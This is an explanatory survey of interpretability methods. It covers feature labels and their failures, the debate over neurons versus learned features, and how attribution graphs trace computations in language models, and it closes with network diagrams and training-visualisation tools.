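Steering shows whether a feature can affect the output. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responds to code for adding numbers. They gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and held the feature at five times its highest normal strength. The model's output was 3, with an explanation that the function returns a sum. The feature never gets that strong naturally, so this doesn't prove that the model uses it for ordinary addition. However, the feature was also among the ten features with the strongest attributions when the model processed real addition code, which is better evidence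 that the model uses it to add.

### Twenty texts out of 10,000

Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 passages and its page displays the 20 with the strongest activations, which is 0.2 percent of them. If the 500 strongest concern the Golden Gate Bridge and the other 9,500 concern bridges in general, all 20 will probably mention the Golden Gate. A random sample of 20 would contain about one such passage, and the reader would choose a different label.

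Labels become less accurate outside a unit's strongest activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that label scores fell significantly when the test used only random fragments of text, although learned features still scored better than the alternatives. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested how easily a unit's texts can be told apart from those of other units. Neurons did about as well as learned features on their strongest texts, but noticeably worse on texts from the whole range of activation. A page that shows only the top 20 texts therefore leaves out the cases in which neurons and learned features differ.

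Showing examples from several levels of activation strength is a simple remedy. Kim and colleagues divided each feature's activations into four levels and took five examples from each.

### Labels that fit badly or miss the point

In that study, three language models labelled each of 16,384 features, and a language model then helped to score the labels. Errors can go unnoticed when similar models do both jobs. Using DECODE, a visual tool for checking the results by hand, an expert found that feature 13143 responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not to "state". The "state" feature described above covered that word. Each label could be accurate, but a reader who relied on one feature's page would not learn that the autoencoder had split one pattern at an arbitrary point.

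Three experts each spent about two hours on the features, and in their results the labels fitted only 45 to 51 percent of them. Another 43 to 46 percent had no coherent pattern to describe. These shares are rough, because each expert made only 138 to 168 judgments by hand and a classifier extended them to the remaining features. On 233 features that the researchers checked more slowly, the experts' own judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65 out of 1, and the classifier's only 0.23 to 0.29. The checked set contained many difficult cases, which probably lowered the classifier's score. Sorting by automated scores alone was worse in one important respect, because it rated 58 percent of the incoherent features as well explained.

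A label can also describe what activates a unit without revealing how the unit affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" to the model's answers to two questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic label describes when it activates and doesn't mention "John".

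A more basic test, similar to the randomization test for heatmaps, is to check whether good labels require a trained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the randomized models. In many cases, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained models, especially in the larger models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists several other methods that give plausible explanations of random networks.

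This is probably because a random network still passes on information about which token it received. A feature that responds only to the token "the" is easy to label, but it doesn't show what the model has learned. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models mostly depended on one or a few tokens, while features from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The label scores didn't reflect this difference.

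In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the model, keeping part of it at or near its random starting values and training the rest. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for label quality and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. Because the restricted autoencoders could still learn a good deal, these results are stronger evidence against the tests than against the features.

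In their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four reproduced about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 percent. The autoencoders found almost only the most common features. Real activations may be structured differently, but a developer can't assume that a low reconstruction error means the autoencoder has found the model's concepts.

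### Goodfire's case for neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. The essay attributes the unreadability of InceptionV1's last layer to the model's architecture and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

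For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main function, 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

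Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself". A list of the texts that activate it would look random to someone who didn't know this history. Another neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the number of jobs depends on how weak an activation the analyst includes. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the 90 percent as a rough guide.

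Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea in more detail in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small networks. To find out what a neuron does, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Goodfire also released a neuron atlas for browsing individual neurons.

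They report three main tests:

- **Removing weak activations.** Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.
- **Predicting activations.** AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description. From this, another model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would activate in a passage, compared with random text.
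- **Simulating a neuron.** Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions. Replacing its strong activations with values predicted from the description repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

The simulation is the most convincing of the three tests because it checks whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. The 95 percent result is less impressive because random text rarely resembles a neuron's topic. It would be harder to tell text about Colorado from text about Utah than from a recipe. The first test uses average loss, which can hide the failure of a rare ability, as it did in the small plus-sign model.

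Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". They set all but about 200 neurons to their average activations, and the model still preferred the right verb almost as strongly as before. Learned features did no better for the same number of units. Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because those comparisons used the output of the whole layer, where the neurons' contributions are mixed. Switching to the neurons' own activations made the necessary set about 100 times smaller.

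Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

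### The case for learned features

The older evidence favours separating neuron activity into features before interpreting it. Templeton and colleagues searched all preceding layers for neurons whose activations resembled those of a random subset of their features. For 82 percent of the features, the best match had a correlation of 0.3 or less. In random samples, neurons were also much harder to interpret than features and often responded to several unrelated contexts. The model they studied dates from early 2024, and Cammarata argues that both models and tools have improved since.

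But neurons in ordinary models also scored low in a recent test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 random neurons and then use each description to predict which of 20 new texts would activate the neuron. Guessing would score 0.5. Neurons in ordinary models scored 0.565 to 0.667, while neurons in a model designed to activate few neurons at a time scored 0.866. This supports the idea that sparsity makes neurons easier to interpret, but the descriptions came from a small model that was shown only the texts that activated each neuron most strongly, whereas Goodfire's agents could run experiments.

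Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input using a few active features. To make the comparison fair, they kept only the most active neurons in each layer.

| Test | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions when the units replace the original layers | Closer to the original, after brief extra training | Less close |
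| Accuracy in rebuilding a layer's output | Lower | Higher |
| Strongest text contains the two-word phrase that the unit was chosen to detect | Close to 0% of phrases | 75.6% of phrases |

Learned features had a real advantage in the last test, which used 1,500 phrases, because neurons rarely specialize in anything as narrow as a single phrase. A mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons did better than the others, at 20.1 percent. The first two results suggest that some of what a transcoder learns improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

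The same study partly explains why the two sides report such different numbers. Across 13 transcoders, many features were near-copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these made up 6 to 37 percent of the features, depending on the model's size, but 58 to 83 percent of the activations, because they are active far more often than other features. Templeton and colleagues sampled from the list of features, which gives rare features as much weight as common ones. They also studied a different part of the model, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Copies of neurons are much less common in the early layers, where learned features may be more useful. But features that don't match neurons vary more between training runs, so it is less certain that they belong to the model.

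Even if single neurons are readable, there may be too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's first test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The original test also left untouched a shared network in Goodfire's own model that processes every token. When the count includes this network, the model looks less sparse and needs about 12 percent of its active neurons.

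These counts measure sparsity, not whether a person can understand each neuron, so they don't refute the claim that 90 percent of poles have one main job. The group plans to test that claim with a labelling study. It is also unclear how far Goodfire's results extend beyond open models. As testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on models whose designs are secret.

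## Steps inside a language model: attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, connect the features active on one prompt into a diagram that leads from the input tokens to the next token. A page about a single neuron or learned feature doesn't show these steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5, the model that Luger and colleagues later studied with HeadVis.

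### A readable replacement for part of the model

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Like an ordinary transcoder, it imitates the model's small layered networks with a few active features, but each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's network and of every later one. The imitation of layer l is

ŷ(l) = Σₖ Σᵢ aᵢ(k) × dᵢ(k→l)

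where k runs over layer l and all earlier layers, aᵢ(k) is the strength of feature i in layer k, and dᵢ(k→l) is the vector that this feature adds in layer l.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the diagrams, because models often repeat the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. But the shorter diagram left out an interaction that the ordinary transcoders showed, in which the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two kinds then reinforced each other.

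Replacing all the small networks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". The largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so the two models would probably agree more often on easier tokens. The transcoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was about 22 percent.

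A replacement whose output differs from the model's half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local" version with two corrections. They fix the attention patterns, and the factors that the model uses to rescale its activations, at their values from the original model's run. They also add error nodes, which supply what the transcoder failed to reproduce at each layer and token. The local version then gives exactly the same output as the original. Because the corrections force this match, it isn't evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way.

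### How strong a link is

The graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The strength of the link from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the activation of the source, and w(s→t) is the amount each unit of that activation adds to the target's input. The weight w sums over every route from source to target, through attention heads and the direct connections between layers. Because the attention patterns are fixed, all these routes are linear, and the target's total input is the sum of its incoming links.

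A feature for Texas might have these three incoming links:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Link strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "State" feature | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.4 |
| Total input | | | 3.0 |

If the Texas feature has a threshold of 1.5 and receives an input of 3, including 2 from the Dallas feature, it activates with a strength of 3. Without the Dallas feature, the input would be 1, which is below the threshold, so the activation would drop to 0. That is a fall of 3, although the link from Dallas has a strength of 2. A link's strength therefore measures the source's contribution in the model's current state, and removing the source can change the activation by more or less than that amount.

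To find which nodes matter for the answer, software converts the links into shares. It ignores their signs and divides each one by the total coming into the same target, so Dallas supplies two thirds of the input to Texas. If Texas supplies half the input to the output "Austin", the route from Dallas through Texas counts for 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. A node's influence is the sum over all its routes to the output. Because the calculation ignores signs, a feature that pushes against the answer can rank as high as one that pushes for it.

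### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. By default, the software keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80 percent of the total influence on the output, then prunes the links between them. This typically leaves one node in ten and one link in 500. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the effects of other settings with the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

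| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph, counting errors and pruned nodes as missing. It falls steadily as more nodes are pruned, with no obvious place to stop pruning. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

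Many pruned graphs still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so researchers group nodes with similar roles into "supernodes". For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. They share a supernode because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. Other groups are looser, such as the one for Michael Jordan in a graph about his sport, which includes features for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

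### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found signs that the model both works out the state first and uses a memorized connection between the two cities. In their simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group labelled "say a capital". Both the "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then activate "say Austin". A direct link also runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

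Researchers tested the graph by setting the activations of one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of their original values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

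For a more specific test, the researchers made a second graph with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified its "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, although some that were not US states needed stronger activation.

In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the swap on Google's much smaller Gemma-2 2B with a similar prompt and reported the probabilities. They multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original strength.

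| Next token | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | Not in the top five | 30.3% |
| San | Not in the top five | 11.2% |

These results are good evidence that both models can use an internal representation of the state to choose the capital. They don't show how much the usual answer depends on that route compared with the direct one, because the interventions used activations far outside the normal range.

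The software selects the nodes and calculates the links, but the two-step explanation also depends on the researchers' judgement. They labelled each feature after reading the texts that activate it, grouped the features and chose which routes to draw. For example, the "Texas" group includes a feature that responds to texts about law and government in the state. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before running the tests, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. The researchers had more freedom with the interventions. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose the strengths by trial and error and typically used the layer where the intervention had the largest effect.

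Some of the agreement between the graph and the tests is also automatic, because the tests keep the attention patterns fixed and hold the outputs of the small networks at set values up to a chosen layer. Up to that layer, the direct effect of one feature on another must match the graph. The informative results are the knock-on effects in later layers and, above all, the change in the model's answer.

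### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this without a formal criterion, and their published examples are successes. A trained reader can often spot the key mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting time spent on the tests.

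Arithmetic is one of the clearest successes for attribution graphs because the researchers could check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the graph shows one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98, which fits the graph because the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading too much into such numbers.

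The full set of sums also revealed mistakes in the researchers' feature labels. Working only from text examples, they had labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represents adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They expect such errors to be worse in areas like refusals of harmful requests, where nobody can list every possible input.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, researchers removed each feature in turn and measured how much the later features changed. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. In another test, they disturbed the local replacement and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (cosine of about 0.8), but they differed more with every further layer, so a single link in the graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of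 links.

### What the graphs leave out

Attention is the largest gap in attribution graphs. In the "Aunt Sally" example of induction, the graph has a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't explain the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified the right option. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this gap made the graphs essentially useless.

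Error nodes can also hide how a model reached its response because, unlike features, they have no incoming links and no readable meaning. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 3.5 a malware request whose letters were scrambled, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

Attribution graphs omit inactive features by default, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Claude Haiku 3.5 has "can't answer" features that are active unless something suppresses them. The name Michael Jordan suppresses them, but the invented name Michael Batkin doesn't. To explain why the model answers a question about Jordan, a researcher has to compare prompts about the two names and add the suppressed features to the graph by hand.

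Each graph covers only one prompt. In a joint review on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind describe the graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. Combining graphs is difficult because the features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

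Transcoders may also split a structure that spans many inputs into separate features. The joint review cites evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task show separate features for particular combinations of digits. The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels, but someone reading only the graph would not discover the helix.

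### Circuit Tracer and the replications

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public version of the method. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built the library, called Circuit Tracer, during fellowships at Anthropic, where two of the method's inventors mentored them. It works with open models of up to 14 billion parameters. People can run it on their own hardware or make graphs of some smaller models on Neuronpedia without writing code.

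The library comes with ready-made transcoders because training them takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one Nvidia H100 chip takes about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and over 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion.

The interface has four panes:

- **The graph** shows all the nodes that survive pruning, and the user can change how many to keep.
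- **Connections** lists the nodes that most affect the selected node and those it most affects.
- **Feature details** shows much the same information as a Neuronpedia feature page.
- **The subgraph** holds the nodes that the user has pinned, grouped and labelled.

The web address of a graph stores these choices, so anyone who opens it can see how the user grouped the nodes. Users can also change a feature's strength and see the effect. When Hanna and colleagues suppressed the "Spanish" features in Gemma-2 2B, the model continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in English. The library doesn't automate labelling and grouping, which Hanna and colleagues describe as highly manual.

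Circuit Tracer's results on Gemma-2 2B support the original findings, but its developers worked closely with the original team. EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own software. EleutherAI released a library, and Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied cross-layer transcoders to GPT-2 Small. Goodfire studied how the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, a task that researchers had already analysed by other means.

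According to the joint review, Goodfire's graphs contained readable features that help with the task, but they differed somewhat from the earlier analysis. Some features worked only for starting years close to 11. Others promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help find a later year. The narrow features may partly reflect the training of transcoders, which rewards having few features active at a time. Across all the groups, the graphs generally made sense, according to the review, but had some unreadable parts and missing pieces. Most were of small models with simpler behaviour than Claude's.

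### Adding attention to the graph

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to cover attention. They break attention scores down into pairs of features, as HeadVis also does, to explain why a head attends to a token. They also needed to know which heads carry each link. The number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so they replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer and linked only neighbouring layers. This makes each head's share of a link easy to calculate. However, the links through the small networks are no longer linear, so they may describe only the model's behaviour very close to the given prompt.

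The new graphs show the missing part of the "Aunt Sally" example. One set of heads first copies information from "Aunt" to the "Sally" that follows it, which marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues prevented these heads from matching on that mark, the model predicted common aunts' names instead of "Sally".

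The researchers also studied how the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They found that some attention heads respond when the colour fits the object and others when it doesn't, whereas they had assumed that the model would first retrieve the banana's colour and then compare. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The links from "banana" did not explain the difference between the two answers until the researchers saw which heads carried them.

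In the attribution graph for the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, error nodes still hide much of how the model computes the "correct answer" feature that the attention heads attend to.

Neuronpedia added a public tool of this kind in April 2026. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents graphs based on a method from the OpenMOSS research group that replaces both the attention layers and the small networks with more readable parts. The graphs work for Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, and show attention features as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Selecting a triangle lists the pairs of features that make it attend from one token to another. One example is a new version of the Dallas graph.

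### Features that enter and leave

An attribution graph starts from the features that are active on the prompt. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested how this set responds to interventions. The study uses TopK autoencoders, which score all their features and keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. A feature just below the cutoff has a strength of zero, but a small change can activate it at nearly full strength.

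For example, three features might score 5, 4.1 and 4.0 in an autoencoder that keeps only the two highest. If removing a feature in the previous layer lowers the second score from 4.1 to 3.9, the autoencoder keeps the third feature instead of the second.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength before | 5 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Graph's prediction | 5 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Actual strength after | 5 | 0 | 4.0 |

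Li removed single features in small Pythia language models and measured the effect on the next layer, using five public pairs of autoencoders on neighbouring layers. In 74 to 89 percent of cases, the removal changed which features the next layer's autoencoder kept. In those cases, the features that entered or left this set made up most of the total change.

On the main pair, the standard graph had a median error of 0.739, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Li's alternative, the "margin graph", adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects the top features again. Its median error was 0.121. When the intervention lowered a feature's strength by only 10 percent, both graphs were accurate.

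The more accurate graph was worse at predicting the model's behaviour. Li inserted each graph's predicted strengths into the model and measured how well they reproduced the intervention's effect on the model's choice between singular and plural verbs.

| Prediction | Mean error in the verb preference |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| No change at all | 0.237 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

When one feature replaces another, the autoencoder's reconstruction changes more than the activations do, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. The output test held that error fixed, so the margin graph overestimated the change. Much of the turnover among features therefore seems to come from the autoencoder rather than the model. The test covers one task and one pair of autoencoders, so the result could differ for others.

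The findings don't transfer directly to Anthropic's graphs, which use transcoders with a separate threshold for each feature. These features can also jump when they cross their thresholds, but Li did not measure how often they do. The standard graph's error was only 0.075 on a pair of autoencoders that keep every positive score, so that features rise smoothly from zero. Most of Circuit Tracer's original transcoders use that smoother rule. The warning is more relevant to the TopK transcoders that the library has also supported since April 2026.

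Ameisen and colleagues' correlation of 0.72 is inconclusive because they measured each change relative to the feature's original activation. This measure works only for features that were already active, so it leaves out any that the intervention activated.

Running the model again is therefore a better way to find out which features would be active after an intervention than reading the answer off the graph. It was also faster than computing the margin graph at the numbers of interventions Li timed on a data-centre chip. A feature's absence from a graph is weak evidence that it is irrelevant, since it may have narrowly missed the cutoff.

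Features near the cutoff also make it harder to compare graphs. Li trained several autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points and tried to reconstruct one graph from another. For the first autoencoder's active features, the reconstruction captured 85 percent of the graph using all of the second autoencoder's features, but only 47 percent using just its active ones. Adding the 10 percent of inactive features closest to the cutoff made up 73 percent of the difference. Two teams could therefore draw noticeably different graphs of the same model on the same prompt, mainly because their autoencoders leave out different features that fall just below the cutoff.

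## Network diagrams and the limits of visual metaphors

The nodes and lines of an attribution graph resemble those of the older network diagram, which shows a model's neurons as circles and the weights between them as lines. A line's colour usually shows whether the weight is positive or negative, and its thickness shows the weight's size. The diagram is a visual metaphor because it uses the look of a familiar thing to show something abstract.

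A diagram of the loan model needs only six circles and eight lines. The line from debt to the first internal unit is twice as thick as the line from income and has a different colour, because the weights are −2 and 1. The lines show eight of the model's eleven parameters. The other three are constants that each belong to a single unit, so they have no line.

### TensorFlow Playground

TensorFlow Playground, a Google teaching tool that runs in a web browser, adds training to this diagram. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. The user picks one of four artificial datasets of points with two coordinates each, adds layers and units, and presses "play". The lines change colour and thickness as the network learns to predict a value for each point.

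Each unit also contains a small heatmap of its response to every pair of coordinates. In the first layer, these heatmaps typically show straight boundaries, which later layers combine into curved regions. The heatmaps can also show that a unit in the middle of the network already separates the data well and that many others contribute little. If the user sets the learning rate (the size of the training steps) to its maximum, the lines can become thick and the heatmaps harsh, which suggests that training has failed.

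The heatmaps are possible because the network has only two inputs, so each point in a square can represent one pair of input values. The loan model's three inputs would need a cube, and an image has thousands of inputs. The colours also take some learning because their meaning varies. On a line, colour shows the sign of a weight, but Smilkov and Carter explain on the tool's website that the background colour of the output square shows the network's prediction, with stronger colours for more confident predictions.

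Smilkov and colleagues report enthusiastic reactions, including gasps from onlookers as a network failed to separate two spirals, but they did not test what people learned.

### NeuroViz and six other tools

TensorFlow Playground shows the weights changing but not the steps that change them. *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) presents a tool that animates these steps for small fully connected networks. Green pulses travel from the inputs to the output, and each neuron displays its activation. Red pulses then carry the error back, and the weights change as the pulses arrive. Each line is labeled with its weight, and pointing at a neuron shows its equation. Users can upload their own data tables.

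The animation does not accurately show the order of events. Standard training software calculates all the corrections from the old weights before it changes any of them. A viewer who takes the red pulses literally might think the last layer changes first and the earlier layers then respond to its new weights.

Sharma and Rawassizadeh compared NeuroViz with six other tools in a study of 31 graduate students in computer science and data science. All had studied neural networks, and 61 percent had used such tools before. The students explored each tool freely for five to seven minutes, in random order, and then filled in a questionnaire. The usability scale runs from 0 to 100, and scores above 68 are better than average.

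| Tool | Usability (0–100) | Workload (1–5, lower is better) | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroViz | 81.0 | 1.68 | 4.20 |
| TensorFlow Playground | 77.8 | 1.75 | 3.93 |
| LLM Visualization | 67.2 | 2.11 | 3.85 |
| Transformer Explainer | 66.9 | 2.15 | 3.89 |
| CNN Explainer | 65.5 | 2.27 | 3.94 |
| GAN Lab | 64.9 | 2.19 | 3.82 |
| Netron | 59.8 | 2.38 | 3.63 |

NeuroViz has the best average on all three measures, but its lead over TensorFlow Playground could easily be due to chance. More participants named TensorFlow Playground the most effective tool, while 10 said they would use NeuroViz regularly, compared with 9 for TensorFlow Playground.

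The paper probably understates NeuroViz's lead over the other five tools. Researchers who make six comparisons need a stricter test than usual, because one may look significant by chance. They can either multiply each p-value by six or divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, but Sharma and Rawassizadeh did both. With both corrections, NeuroViz was significantly more usable than four tools, and no difference in workload was significant. With only one, it did significantly better than every tool except TensorFlow Playground on both usability and workload. On trust, it did significantly better than only Netron, whether one or both corrections are applied.

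These scores measure how students felt about the tools after a few minutes. Nobody tested whether the students understood training better afterwards, and ratings are a poor substitute for such a test, as the 818-person experiment with loan charts showed. The tools also have different purposes. Netron, for example, draws the structure of a finished model and doesn't train anything, so its low score may reflect its purpose as much as its quality. The scores for LLM Visualization and Transformer Explainer came from a separate round of data collection, which makes comparisons with them less certain.

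The participants already knew the material, and one said a newcomer might not follow what was going on. The study also can't show whether network diagrams help people understand large models. One of the built-in datasets has four input variables and three flower classes, and every weight of a network that size fits on the screen.

### A layer with 16.8 million lines

A layer that links 4,096 units to another 4,096, a common size in language models, has 16,777,216 weights. A 3840 by 2160 screen has 8,294,400 pixels, enough to show about half of those weights at one pixel each. A network diagram needs far more space because it draws each weight as a line. If 4,096 units stood in a column on that screen, each would get about half a pixel of height. A model with 8 billion parameters would fill nearly 1,000 such screens, even at one pixel per parameter.

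Designers can aggregate the weights, filter them or let the user zoom in.

Averaging the weights in blocks of 64 by 64 reduces the layer to 4,096 cells, which fit easily on a screen. But a block in which half the weights are 3 and half are −3 averages to zero, so it looks the same as a block of zeros. Averaging the absolute values of the weights would distinguish the two blocks but lose the signs.

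A tool can also group a model's parts by function. *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow* (Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov et al., 2017) presents the TensorFlow Graph Visualizer, which draws a model's operations instead of its neurons. It groups operations according to the hierarchy in the developers' source code, so a whole layer can become one box, and moves less critical ones out of the main layout. The diagram shows developers how the parts of a large model fit together, but it leaves out the values of the weights, so it looks the same before and after training.

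Filtering a network diagram to keep only the largest 0.01 percent of the weights leaves 1,678 lines. But many small weights can together matter more than a large one. When every activation is 1, a thousand weights of 0.01 add 10 to a unit's input, while a single weight of 3 adds 3. The size of a weight can also be arbitrary. The rescaling that distorted the maps of activations would change which lines the filter keeps without changing the model's outputs.

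Zooming in recovers exact values for a small part of the model. In *iNNspector*, Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024) present a system that lets developers move from comparing several models down to a single neuron. They built it partly because developers often judge models by accuracy and loss, which compress so much information that they hide the model's inner workings. But someone who zooms in loses sight of the rest of the model and has to know where to look. Spending ten seconds on each unit in a layer of 4,096 would take more than 11 hours.

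### Loss landscapes

A loss landscape presents training as a walk downhill. Each position on the ground stands for one setting of all the weights, and the height stands for the loss at that setting. Much of this metaphor is exact. The slope corresponds to the gradient, and *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) defines sharpness as the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

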